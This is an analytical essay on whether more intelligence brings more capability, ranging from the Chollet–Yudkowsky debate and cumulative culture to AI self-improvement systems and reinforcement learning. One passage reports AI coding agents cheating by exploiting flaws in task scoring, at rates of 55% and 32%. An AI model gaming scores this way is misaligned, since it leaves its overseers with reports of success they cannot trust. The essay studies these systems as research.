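Before the first toss, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of one half. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about 67%. Within a couple of hundred tosses, it does almost as well on the 73% coin as the method designed for that coin, and it can also learn the bias of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. But if the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon sees the pattern and gets nearly every toss right.

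If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, none of these predictors would do better than guessing, as the theorem implies. But the real world is full of patterns, so some predictors work in far more situations than others. Yudkowsky's reply succeeds on this point. Humans, unlike octopuses, can work on the Moon, and it seems reasonable to call that a difference in general intelligence.

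Chollet's second premise is stronger. He points out that children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human intelligence and may never learn a language. Yudkowsky replies that the visual cortex also needs light in childhood to develop properly, yet nobody thinks the light contains the ability to see. Light and other people were always present as humans evolved, so the brain could evolve to depend on both. These children therefore don't prove Chollet's point, but their cases still show that a human brain achieves little by itself.

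Yudkowsky's better evidence is AlphaGo Zero. Human Go masters learn from many recorded games and from other masters, and even the most talented person would lose to a professional if they had to work out the game's strategy alone. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the knowledge that civilisation had accumulated about Go without studying a single human game. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself, with a clear result each time. Medicine has no such simulator, and much of what civilisation knows about drugs came from waiting to see what happened to patients.

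He also cites a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat thousands of players who discussed their moves online and had help from four strong young players. Combining many brains is evidently not equivalent to having a better one. But Kasparov had learned from centuries of other people's chess, so the match doesn't show what a brain can do without a culture.

The remaining premise is about bottlenecks. Chollet wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster while their computers stayed the same. He guesses that the field might move 50 times faster. It is possible to work out what that guess assumes. If researchers spend a share *b* of a project thinking and the rest waiting for experiments, then thinking *s* times faster speeds up the project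 by

1 / ((1 − *b*) + *b*/*s*)

With *s* = 1,000 and half the time spent thinking, the project goes only twice as fast. If thinking takes 90% of the time, it goes about ten times as fast. A fifty-fold gain requires thinking to take about 98% of the time. Chollet's claim requires thinking to take very little of the time. At 10%, infinitely fast researchers would finish only 11% faster. The true share surely differs between fields, and it can change because, as Yudkowsky says, fast thinkers would switch to smaller experiments that finish sooner. Better thinking could also save time by helping people skip unnecessary experiments, which the formula leaves out.

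Yudkowsky partly agrees with Chollet that recent scientific progress has been linear, which he blames on how institutions run science. He disagrees about the last ten thousand years, citing the growth of the world economy. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has some sympathy for Chollet's essay but also disagrees that progress has been linear. He thinks science has accelerated because it produces tools that help with more science, and that a larger population of faster minds would speed it up further, even if they were otherwise average.

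### What people get from one another

Research on cumulative culture, the way knowledge builds up over generations, supports much of Chollet's second premise. In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers made the cakes too, but didn't follow the whole method, which probably matters because raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. They ate large amounts of it, grew weaker and died. A third man, John King, survived by living with the Yandruwandha. The explorers had brains as good as anyone's but didn't know the full recipe, which no single person had worked out.

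Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna call a society's network of minds its "collective brain". They argue that the rate of innovation depends on how many people there are, how well connected they are, and how accurately they copy one another. In 2014, they and two colleagues tested part of this theory. Participants tried to recreate a complicated image with unfamiliar software, then wrote instructions for the next "generation". Some received instructions from one predecessor and others from five. Over ten generations, performance improved greatly among participants with five teachers but barely among those with one.

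Evidence from real societies is harder to interpret. Henrich has argued that Tasmanians lost skills such as making bone tools after rising seas cut them off from the mainland, because their population was too small to preserve every skill. Some archaeologists reply that people may have stopped needing those tools, and that population size often doesn't predict how complex a society's technology is.

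The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further, arguing in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that people learn from their culture how to think as well as what to think. Earlier theorists mostly treated culture as a source of information for the brain to process. Heyes thinks some of the mental processes are cultural too, including imitation, language and the ability to work out what other people believe. In her account, genes provide a starting point, such as an interest in faces and a powerful general ability to learn, and children develop the rest in the same way that they learn to read.

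Some of her evidence comes from deaf adults in Nicaragua who grew up with the earliest form of a new sign language, which had few signs for words like "think" and "know". Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that these adults were worse than younger signers at predicting what someone with a mistaken belief would do. They improved over the next two years, after learning more of those signs. This suggests that language helps people reason about beliefs, though it might only help them show an ability they already had. Some experiments suggest that babies are sensitive to other people's mistaken beliefs before they can talk, but other laboratories have had trouble repeating those results.

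If Heyes is right, culture has been rewriting some of the brain's algorithms for thousands of years, and Yudkowsky's history, in which farming and science left those algorithms unchanged, needs correcting. That still wouldn't raise the limit on human capability, since the brain was always able to learn these ways of thinking, just as it was always able to learn to read.

Better brains might still change a lot. In Henrich's own theory, larger brains evolved partly because they could take in more culture. The collective brain depends partly on how well each person learns from others, and that would improve if brains copied more accurately or learned twice as much from each teacher.

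### Whether Chollet has changed his mind

In a 2017 essay, Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) called for a definition of intelligence that would let people compare systems with each other and with humans. He can still say that all intelligence is limited in scope, but he now treats intelligence as something a system can have more or less of.

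Chollet has been consistent about feedback in self-improving systems. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he said that recursive self-improvement is real but doesn't usually lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another the bottleneck. In *Future of AI*, a chapter of his textbook Deep Learning with Python, he imagines AI systems that share a library of reusable programs, so that each problem would need solving only once and the systems would keep improving. This is close to Henrich's collective brain, with machines as its members.

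Chollet's ambitions are harder to reconcile with the essay. In 2024 he co-founded Ndea, an AI laboratory that hopes to achieve "unprecedented scientific progress in our lifetime", according to Y Combinator's *Ndea*. VentureBeat's *Forget Nvidia* (2025) describes Ndea's goal as AI that keeps improving by itself with "no bottlenecks in sight", whereas the essay said that bottlenecks inevitably appear. By March 2026, Chollet expected artificial general intelligence by about 2030 and wanted to remove humans from the improvement process, according to Summify's podcast summary *François Chollet*. He seems to have become much more optimistic about how fast such a system could improve. He could still believe that it would eventually run into external limits, since a laboratory's goals are not predictions.

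Chollet also has a newer argument for why better minds would add little. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and criticises a post in which Chollet describes intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into knowledge it can use in new situations. He thinks this efficiency has a maximum and that people are already fairly close to it, so he compares raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower. He expects machines to have more speed, memory and recall, but thinks people can get most of those from tools. This differs from his 2017 argument that the environment was the bottleneck, and it brings him close to Deutsch.

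### Whether anything is beyond human understanding

Deutsch's argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) starts from Turing's discovery that a single machine can run every program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. In 1985 Deutsch extended this to physics, arguing that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical process to any desired accuracy. The thinking of an alien or an AI is a physical process, so some program can reproduce it. People can also carry out any program, at least with enough paper. Deutsch concludes that no mind could have a kind of thought that humans couldn't. Another mind might think faster or hold more in mind at once, but humans can use computers to make up the difference.

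The weak step in the argument is from carrying out a program to understanding something. The person who works through an AI model's printed weights by hand ends up with a proof but no idea why it is true. Deutsch could answer that understanding is itself a program, which the person could run in their own mind instead of on paper. But universality doesn't guarantee that this program would fit in a human brain, or that there is a way to learn it. Deutsch's own answer is that people are "universal explainers", who can always make progress by guessing at explanations and criticising them, but Turing's theorem doesn't prove this claim about human creativity.

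Deutsch also concedes more than he may seem to. If speed and memory are all that is left to improve, then the imaginary treatment that doubles working memory improves one of the two. How much that matters depends on how well a notebook can replace the extra memory. If the extra memory only saves people from looking things up, then people without it can still understand the same things, but more slowly. A proof that takes an hour to follow with everything in mind might take ten hours with notes.

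Towell thinks a notebook doesn't address the real limit, because a person can write down 500 variables but think about only a handful together, and so will miss any pattern that doesn't show up in a handful. This is wrong as stated. If a lamp is on whenever an even number of 500 switches are up, nobody can tell whether it is on from the positions of a handful of switches, or even of 499. Yet a child can work it out by going along the row and keeping track of whether the number of "up" switches so far is even or odd, which takes almost no memory.

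The child, however, has been told the rule. People often find an unknown rule by noticing something about what they have in mind, and nobody notices a connection between two pages of a notebook without thinking about both. This is the best reason to believe that working memory does something paper can't. Towell's main example is AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins from thousands of interactions between their parts. Scientists had tried for decades to make such predictions, and no person can follow how AlphaFold arrives at one. But people built AlphaFold, and Deutsch would count it as a human success with a better tool. Towell counts predicting protein shapes as a problem that humans could hand over but not understand.

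### Geniuses and chimpanzees

Chollet also pointed to people with extremely high IQs. If the brain determined what a person could achieve, he wrote, they would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world. Barak agrees that intelligence alone rarely brings influence, and mentions William James Sidis, who entered Harvard at 11 but spent much of his adult life in minor clerical jobs.

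The first half of the prediction has arguably come true. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom MIRI quotes, responded to the prediction by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Sidis's case alone doesn't show much either, since many other things can go wrong in a life. A long-running American study has followed people who scored in the top 1% in mathematics at about 13. Those near the top of that group earned more doctorates and patents than those near the bottom, so extra ability seems to help even at the high end, though some of the difference may come from the opportunities that high scores bring.

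Yudkowsky thinks the failure of geniuses to take over the world is weak evidence about what minds outside the human range could do. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. Nor could Einstein have had complicated mental machinery that others lacked. Suppose a new ability needs ten genes working together, and half the population carries each one. Only one person in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, would have all ten, so natural selection could rarely favour the combination. Complicated machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone already has most of it. On this view, all humans share the same basic mental design with small variations, so comparing them can't show what a different design would do.

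This argument is convincing. Most healthy adults hold between two and six items in mind on the test with coloured squares, so even the most gifted people are not examples of someone who can hold eight. But the argument only removes a reason for thinking that more intelligence would achieve little, and gives no reason to think that more intelligence would achieve a lot.

Yudkowsky compares humans with chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours. The cleverest chimpanzee will never build a rocket, but chimpanzees would be wrong to conclude that no primate could. Raising a chimpanzee as a human would help separate the effect of the brain from that of culture, and several people have tried it. Viki, whom Keith and Catherine Hayes brought up in their home from infancy, learned to say about four words. Washoe, whose trainers used sign language because chimpanzees can't control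 their voices well, learned about 130 signs but little or no grammar. So culture achieves little without the right kind of brain. Since a human brain also achieves little without culture, it makes little sense to ask which of the two is "the" source of human ability.

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-year-old children. The children were no better than the chimpanzees at most problems about space, quantities and causes, but far better at learning by watching someone else. Older children would do better at everything, partly because of what they had learned from other people. The decisive difference may therefore have been a brain that could absorb culture. Humans already have one, so a further increase in intelligence might add much less to what they can do.

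Timing is also a problem for the comparison with chimpanzees. People with brains about as large as ours have existed for some 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time they made stone tools. The comparison shows that one past change in brains had enormous effects, but they took hundreds of thousands of years to appear.

### What doubling a student's working memory would do

Suppose the student who takes the imaginary treatment has an identical twin who doesn't. Both get the same teachers, library, computers and paper, and spend ten years doing mathematics.

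Yudkowsky would have to predict that the treated twin masters things the other never does, even with good notes. He would not have to predict that she transforms mathematics, since the treatment changes only one part of her brain and does not make her think faster. But he should expect a thousand researchers like her to make discoveries that a thousand ordinary ones would not. If they didn't, that would be evidence that redesigning a mind achieves little more than teaching it does.

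Chollet's 2017 argument implies that she would do better on memory tests but have much the same career as her sister, because both twins depend on the same colleagues, problems and tools. His more recent argument implies nearly the same outcome, provided both twins can write things down.

If the collective brain account is right, treating one person should make little difference, but treating a whole population should make a great deal, because people who could hold longer procedures in mind would copy them with fewer mistakes. If Heyes is right, the benefit might also come late. Mathematicians have developed their notation and methods for people who can hold about four things in mind, and the treated twin would learn those methods. It could take a generation of people like her to invent better ones, much as Faloon needed months to find out what his memory could do.

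Deutsch has to predict that the untreated twin can understand every proof her sister finds, given enough paper and time. He can accept that she will be slower and will find fewer proofs in ten years. A single proof that she could never understand would count heavily against his view, though it would be hard to show that more time wouldn't help.

The twins would therefore need to take two tests, one with a deadline and one without, with notes allowed in both. People's scores on tests of working memory and reasoning are linked, which is a reason to expect the treated twin to be ahead when time is short. But people usually take those tests without a notebook, so the results don't show how much a notebook would reduce her lead.

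## AI systems that improve while their weights stay fixed

Nobody can run the experiment with the twins, but engineers can run a similar one on an AI model by holding its weights fixed and changing everything around them. Any improvement must then come from the scaffold or from extra computing time. People have usually written scaffolds by hand, but since about 2023, researchers have been getting AI systems to rewrite their own.

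The idea is older than language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could modify its own rules of thumb, but it depended on its user to throw out the bad ones (Ren, Chen and colleagues, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help, but such proofs are almost never possible in practice. In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published the Self-Taught Optimizer, which relied on measurement instead of proof. It was a short program that asked a language model to improve other programs, and the researchers ran it on its own code. It got better at improving programs with GPT-4 but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5.

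### How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself

The best-known system of this kind is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It starts as a simple coding agent built around a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has one tool that runs commands and another that can only show or replace a whole file at a time.

In each round, the system picks a "parent" from an archive of earlier versions. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the logs of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child. The system tests the child on 10 coding tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on 200 if it is among the best so far.

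A simpler loop would keep the child only if its score rose. The DGM keeps every child that still works, since a change that lowers the score now may make a better one possible later. About half of the children pass this test. The system still favours good parents, especially those it has not used much. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and already has *n* working children, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

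1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

An agent that solves half of its tasks and has no children is about ten times as likely to become a parent as a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the stronger agent has four children, it is only about twice as likely.

Over 80 rounds, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software, rose from 20% to 50%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. A separate run raised the success rate on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

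A human programmer could have made any of the changes the DGM made to itself. It rewrote its editor so that it could view specific lines and replace specific text. It started making several attempts at a task and calling the model again to choose between them. It also added a check that rejects an attempt if it changes no files, or only test files, and then tries again.

Most of the gain remained even when the improver stayed the same. In one comparison, the original agent made all the changes to its descendants, and the score still reached 39%, a gain of 19 points compared with the full system's 30. The other 11 points may have come from improved agents being better at changing themselves, but the full system also cost more than twice as much to run. When the researchers dropped the archive and always built on the latest version, the score reached only 23%.

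The scaffold that the DGM evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also helped other models on SWE-bench, which suggests that the DGM had found more than tricks suited to that one model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one, while OpenAI's o3-mini went from 23% to 33%. On Polyglot, a scaffold evolved with o3-mini barely helped other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%, or about three more exercises out of 225 in each case. Zhang and colleagues count both sets of results as evidence that the gains are general, but the Polyglot gains are too small to show much.

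### Improving the improver

The DGM can't change the procedure that turns failures into suggestions, and that procedure is designed for coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made it editable too. In their main experiments, the model, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. The system worked simultaneously on predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and on designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. It gave itself a record of how each version had scored and a memory for what it had learned. In one note in that memory, it wrote that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two.

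The researchers then tested whether the improver had become better at improving agents in general. They froze it and gave it 50 rounds to produce an agent that could grade solutions to olympiad maths problems, a task it had never worked on. The best grader it produced scored 0.63 in a typical run, compared with 0 for the best grader from the original improver. When they transferred only the improving part, without the agent it had been working on, the score was still 0.62.

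This is good evidence of better self-improvement, but the gain looks larger than it was because the original agent scored 0 for putting its answers in the wrong format. Some of the gain came from learning how to submit an answer. When the researchers let both systems keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, the one that started from scratch reached 0.61 and the one with the evolved improver reached 0.64, a difference that could easily be chance. The experience gave the system a head start, but there is no clear sign that it raised the level the system would eventually reach. Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

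The DGM's better agents also tended to cost more per task, so some of their gains may have come from spending more. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by giving every version the same dollar budget per task. Their system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that does AI research, such as training models and designing algorithms. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that were not used to select it, including one on weather forecasting.

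Some of the gain probably came from using the budget better. The original agent sent the model a full history of its work at every step, so its prompts kept growing. The evolved agent sent a short summary instead, which made prompts up to 50 times shorter and left money for more attempts. It also switched between five styles of solution when it got stuck, while the original kept refining its best solution. Like Faloon's running times, these methods make better use of an existing capacity without changing it.

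On a separate set of programming tasks, the rate at which agents cheated by exploiting flaws in the scoring fell from 55% to 32%, even though choosing agents by their scores could have favoured those that cheat.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether an improved agent was better at running the improvement loop. They put one in charge for 50 rounds and compared it with the engineers' agent, with three runs of each. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent seemed to reach that level sooner, but the runs varied too much to confirm this. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) concludes that research agents have not yet turned progress on their tasks into a lasting improvement in how they improve. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reach a similar conclusion about the wider field, though they accept that some systems have become better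 at producing updates in limited settings.

### When a stronger model does the rewriting

"Self-improvement" is a loose description of some of these systems. In AIDE², Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote agents that ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, do not claim that the improver and the improved are the same. Their improver is a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, which rewrites the scaffold around another, frozen model. It can read the code, scores and logs of every earlier version. The median version it produced got 34.6% on a set of classification tasks when it could read only code and scores, and 50.0% when it could also read the logs.

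On three final tests with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, average accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best scaffold designed by people. Accuracy at predicting criminal charges from a description of a case rose from 29% to 45%, but accuracy at predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction fell from 16% to 14%. A scaffold that chooses which worked examples to show a model may not help if the model can't learn enough from them. In a separate experiment, a scaffold for olympiad-level maths raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models that were not used in the search.

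A strong model can put some of its knowledge into a scaffold, much as the experimenters taught Faloon's system to a second runner. These results therefore show what a weaker model can do with help, which may be more than it could work out alone. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) uses no outside helper, but it also trains the model's weights.

### What it costs to check a change

These systems use far more resources to check whether a change helps than to write it. *The RSI Tax* (2026) breaks down the tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) that they use for improvement. Checking changes took 75% of Meta-Harness's tokens, and writing them took less than 6%. For EvoSkill, a similar system, the figures were 78% and 0.2%. In the DGM, testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. If about 40 of the 80 agents it generated reached that test, those tests alone cost about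 $14,000.

Smaller improvements also take more testing to detect. An agent with an even chance of solving each of 60 tasks will usually score between 37% and 63%, so a real gain of 3 percentage points would be easy to miss. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many tasks. A system that has already made the easy improvements may therefore slow down simply because it can no longer run enough tasks to tell good changes from bad ones.

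In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) tried to do without these tests. Their system, ELITE, makes seven separate changes to copies of the same parent. The model then reads the resulting code and builds one child that combines the changes it predicts will work together. Automatic checks confirm that the child runs, but nobody measures how well it solves tasks until the end. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash frozen, the agent's success rate on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. The DGM, starting from the same agent, reached 86.7%, a difference of less than one task. It took 43 hours and cost about $45, compared with 5 hours and about $8 for ELITE.

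The DGM chose its agents by their scores on those 60 tasks, which also seems to have done some harm. It gained 27 points on those tasks but lost about a point on each of two other benchmarks, where ELITE gained 9 and 5 points. The DGM seems to have overfitted to the tasks it was tested on. The evidence was weaker with a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, with which the DGM gained 6 points on one of the other benchmarks. But a system still needs some checks. When the researchers removed the automatic ones, the final agents were worse than the starting agent.

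### Why the gains shrink

In one ELITE run, the first accepted rewrite raised the success rate from 60% to 81.7%, and the next four added only 5 points in total. A fixed ceiling would make gains shrink like this, but so would several other things. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had the same difficulty when they gave coding agents four rounds to fix each of 55 software problems, using two frozen models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku. The agents revised their answers but not their scaffolds, a simpler process than the DGM's.

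The average round-to-round gain in a task's best score shrank from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 with Sonnet, and from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033 with Haiku. However, the average included tasks that the agents had already solved, which could not improve further, and the remaining tasks were the hard ones. The agents also stopped as soon as they solved a task, so nobody knows what further rounds would have done.

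Suppose an agent faces 100 tasks and, in each round, has a 50% chance of solving each task that remains. It will solve about 50 in the first round, 25 in the second and 12 or 13 in the third. The number of newly solved tasks shrinks towards zero even though the agent is as good as ever and would eventually solve them all.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also looked at 401 sessions in which programmers at a software company worked with AI. Each time the programmers saved their work, they had typically changed about 77% as much code as the time before. The changes also shrank in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools existed, with each change about 86% as large as the one before. People often make large changes first and then polish, so the slowdown in the AI sessions may have nothing to do with the AI approaching its limit.

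The researchers have proposed but not run an experiment that could settle the question. It would give the same fixed model four scaffolds in turn. The first would provide no tools, the second would let the model run tests, the third would also let it search code, and the fourth would let it write and keep new tools. With each scaffold, the model would work on the same tasks for the same number of rounds, continuing even after it succeeded. If the more capable scaffolds let the model solve tasks that it never solved with the simpler ones in any number of attempts, they would have extended what it can do. If they let it solve the same tasks sooner, they would only have made it more efficient.

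### More computing time for each answer

An agent doesn't need a new scaffold to try again. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With a 1% chance per attempt, a hundred attempts succeed 63% of the time. With no chance at all, a million attempts achieve nothing.

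Most benchmarks mix easy, hard and impossible tasks. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, a model has a 50% chance per attempt on 20 of them, a 5% chance on another 20, a 0.5% chance on another 20, and no chance on the last 40. With one attempt at each task, the model solves about 11. With ten attempts it solves about 29, with a hundred about 48, and with a thousand about 60. More attempts won't help after that. Because each tenfold increase in attempts adds a similar number of solved tasks for a while, the limit can be hard to predict.

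In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues measured how much models gain from repeated attempts at the same problem. An open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% of the problems on one version of SWE-bench with a single attempt each, and 56% with 250 attempts. Programmers can often pick out a correct attempt by running tests, but without a reliable check, most of the benefit disappears. In the same study, a small Llama model found the right answer to more than 95% of a sample of maths problems at least once in 10,000 attempts. Its most common answer was right for only about 40% of the problems, and this hardly improved after the first hundred attempts.

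Voting fails when the voters make the same mistakes. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared 30 agents from one model family and found that a majority failed on 23 of the 55 tasks. On at least one task, all 30 agents failed. Agents built on models from different companies might do better, but the researchers did not test any.

A model can also spend the extra time on one longer chain of reasoning. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it reported that the model's accuracy on a difficult American maths competition rose steadily each time the company multiplied the computing power used per answer. The model got 74% of the problems right with one attempt each, 83% when the most common of 64 answers was used, and 93% when a trained scoring system chose among 1,000. Going from 74% to 93% took about a thousand times as much computing. Newer models get nearly all such problems right on the first attempt.

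### Whether a better scaffold raises the ceiling or reveals it

The DGM's scaffold tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on SWE-bench without changing the model's weights. One reading is that the model already had the ability and the original scaffold limited it. An agent that has to replace a whole file to change one line will make mistakes that have little to do with how well it understands the code. On this view, the DGM's case resembles that of Faloon, whose brain was already capable of recalling 79 digits but needed the right method.

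Human programmers had already built a scaffold, OpenHands, that solved 51% of the same 200 tasks with the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The DGM's 50% was a large improvement on its starting point, but no better than what people already knew the model could do. The result therefore falls short of the threshold for a substantial upgrade, which requires success on tasks that the earlier system could not do with any known scaffold.

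The other reading counts the scaffold as part of the system. Nobody uses a set of weights by itself, and a customer who buys a coding agent cares whether the whole system works. An agent that has built itself a memory and better tools can do things it could not do before. People who say that a scaffold only reveals ability also risk making their claim impossible to refute, because they could say the same about any improvement, however large. To avoid this, they would need to estimate a model's ceiling in advance and accept that they were wrong if the model exceeded it with a new scaffold.

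The second reading is more useful for judging what an AI system might do next month. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that companies' safety frameworks mostly schedule new assessments around training, so companies could miss a large gain that came from the scaffold alone. But the first reading is better for deciding whether anyone has redesigned a mind, because the old model becomes identical to the new system once it gets the new scaffold and the same amount of time. The tools in these experiments, such as editors, memories and rules for trying again, also couldn't have done the tasks without the model.

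The choice of model still determines much of what a scaffold can achieve. Ren and colleagues started DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Plus with the same scaffold and tried three ways of improving it. On all three benchmarks, DeepSeek with the original scaffold did better than Qwen with the best scaffold any method found.

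## Whether retraining a model adds ability or brings out what it had

If the model limits what a scaffold can achieve, the next step is to change the model. But a retrained model may score higher only because it does more reliably what it could already do some of the time. That is not a substantial upgrade if a known scaffold could have made the old model just as reliable. Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether one popular kind of training adds new abilities.

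### How a model learns from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems whose answers a program can check, as in maths and coding. The model attempts each problem several times, often eight. A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

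Suppose two of the eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so a correct attempt is 0.75 above average and a wrong one is 0.25 below. A common version of the algorithm divides these differences by the standard deviation, 0.43, which gives 1.73 and −0.58. The results determine how strongly the algorithm encourages or discourages each attempt.

If all eight attempts fail, they all score the average, so the algorithm has none to reinforce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the hardest problems therefore contribute nothing to this kind of training. A problem that the model solves once in 200 attempts will produce eight failures about 96% of the time. Partial credit can help. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models learned from problems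 they had never solved, once the rewards were more detailed than right or wrong.

Reinforcement learning can create ability in other settings, as AlphaGo Zero showed. Every game of Go has a winner, so a program that plays against itself always has a success to learn from. A language model given a maths problem far beyond its ability may never produce a correct answer to learn from.

### Comparing a model with its former self

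One way to look for new ability is to give the base model and the retrained model many attempts at each problem and compare their pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the base model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, its pass@64 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. Retraining might raise its pass@1 tenfold, to 50%, but its pass@64 could rise by only about 4 percentage points. If a model has no chance of solving a problem, its pass@k is zero however many attempts it gets.

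Pass@*k* is the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, each of which the base model solves 5% of the time. If training raises both rates to 90%, the retrained model is far ahead at *k* = 1, but the two models' curves nearly meet at *k* = 64, because training has made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve. If training raises one rate to 90% and reduces the other to zero, average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%. The curves cross because the model has lost a solution it used to find occasionally. If the retrained model stays well ahead however large *k* gets, it is probably solving problems that the base model can't.

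In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with their retrained versions on maths, programming and problems with images. The retrained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its retrained version when each had 128 attempts. In another training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

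On AIME 2024, a difficult American maths competition, one base model could solve nearly all the problems that its retrained version could. The base model also gave a fairly high probability to the retrained model's solutions, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the retrained models' reasoning came from the base models and stayed within the same limits.

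Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, gave a different result. A distilled model stayed clearly above its base model throughout the curve. The stronger model's solutions had apparently taught it new ways to reason.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) also reports crossing curves. Reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of the model Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 correct answers out of 30, so the fall could come from a single problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that such losses can occur when training settles on a wrong approach to a problem before the rare correct one has turned up, which makes the correct one even rarer.

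### Evidence of new solutions

Other researchers think reinforcement learning can add ability. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* that training for much longer, on more varied problems, lets a model solve some problems that its base model never solves.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that losses on some problems have been hiding gains on others. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 maths problems and kept testing it on problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some of these became solvable, mostly early in training. But the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total it could solve fell.

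They blame the losses on too much practice. If a model gets a problem right in one attempt out of eight on average, it will almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts, so more practice on that problem can't raise pass@256. The extra practice does make the model's attempts less varied. Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

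Chen and colleagues then gave more weight to problems that the model rarely or never solved. Their version can learn from eight failures without a correct attempt for comparison, because it discourages every wrong attempt and so makes other approaches more likely. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Benchmark | Base model, 1 attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | Ordinary training, 256 attempts | Adjusted training, 1 attempt | Adjusted training, 256 attempts |
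|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 75.6 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 37.1 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 37.1 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

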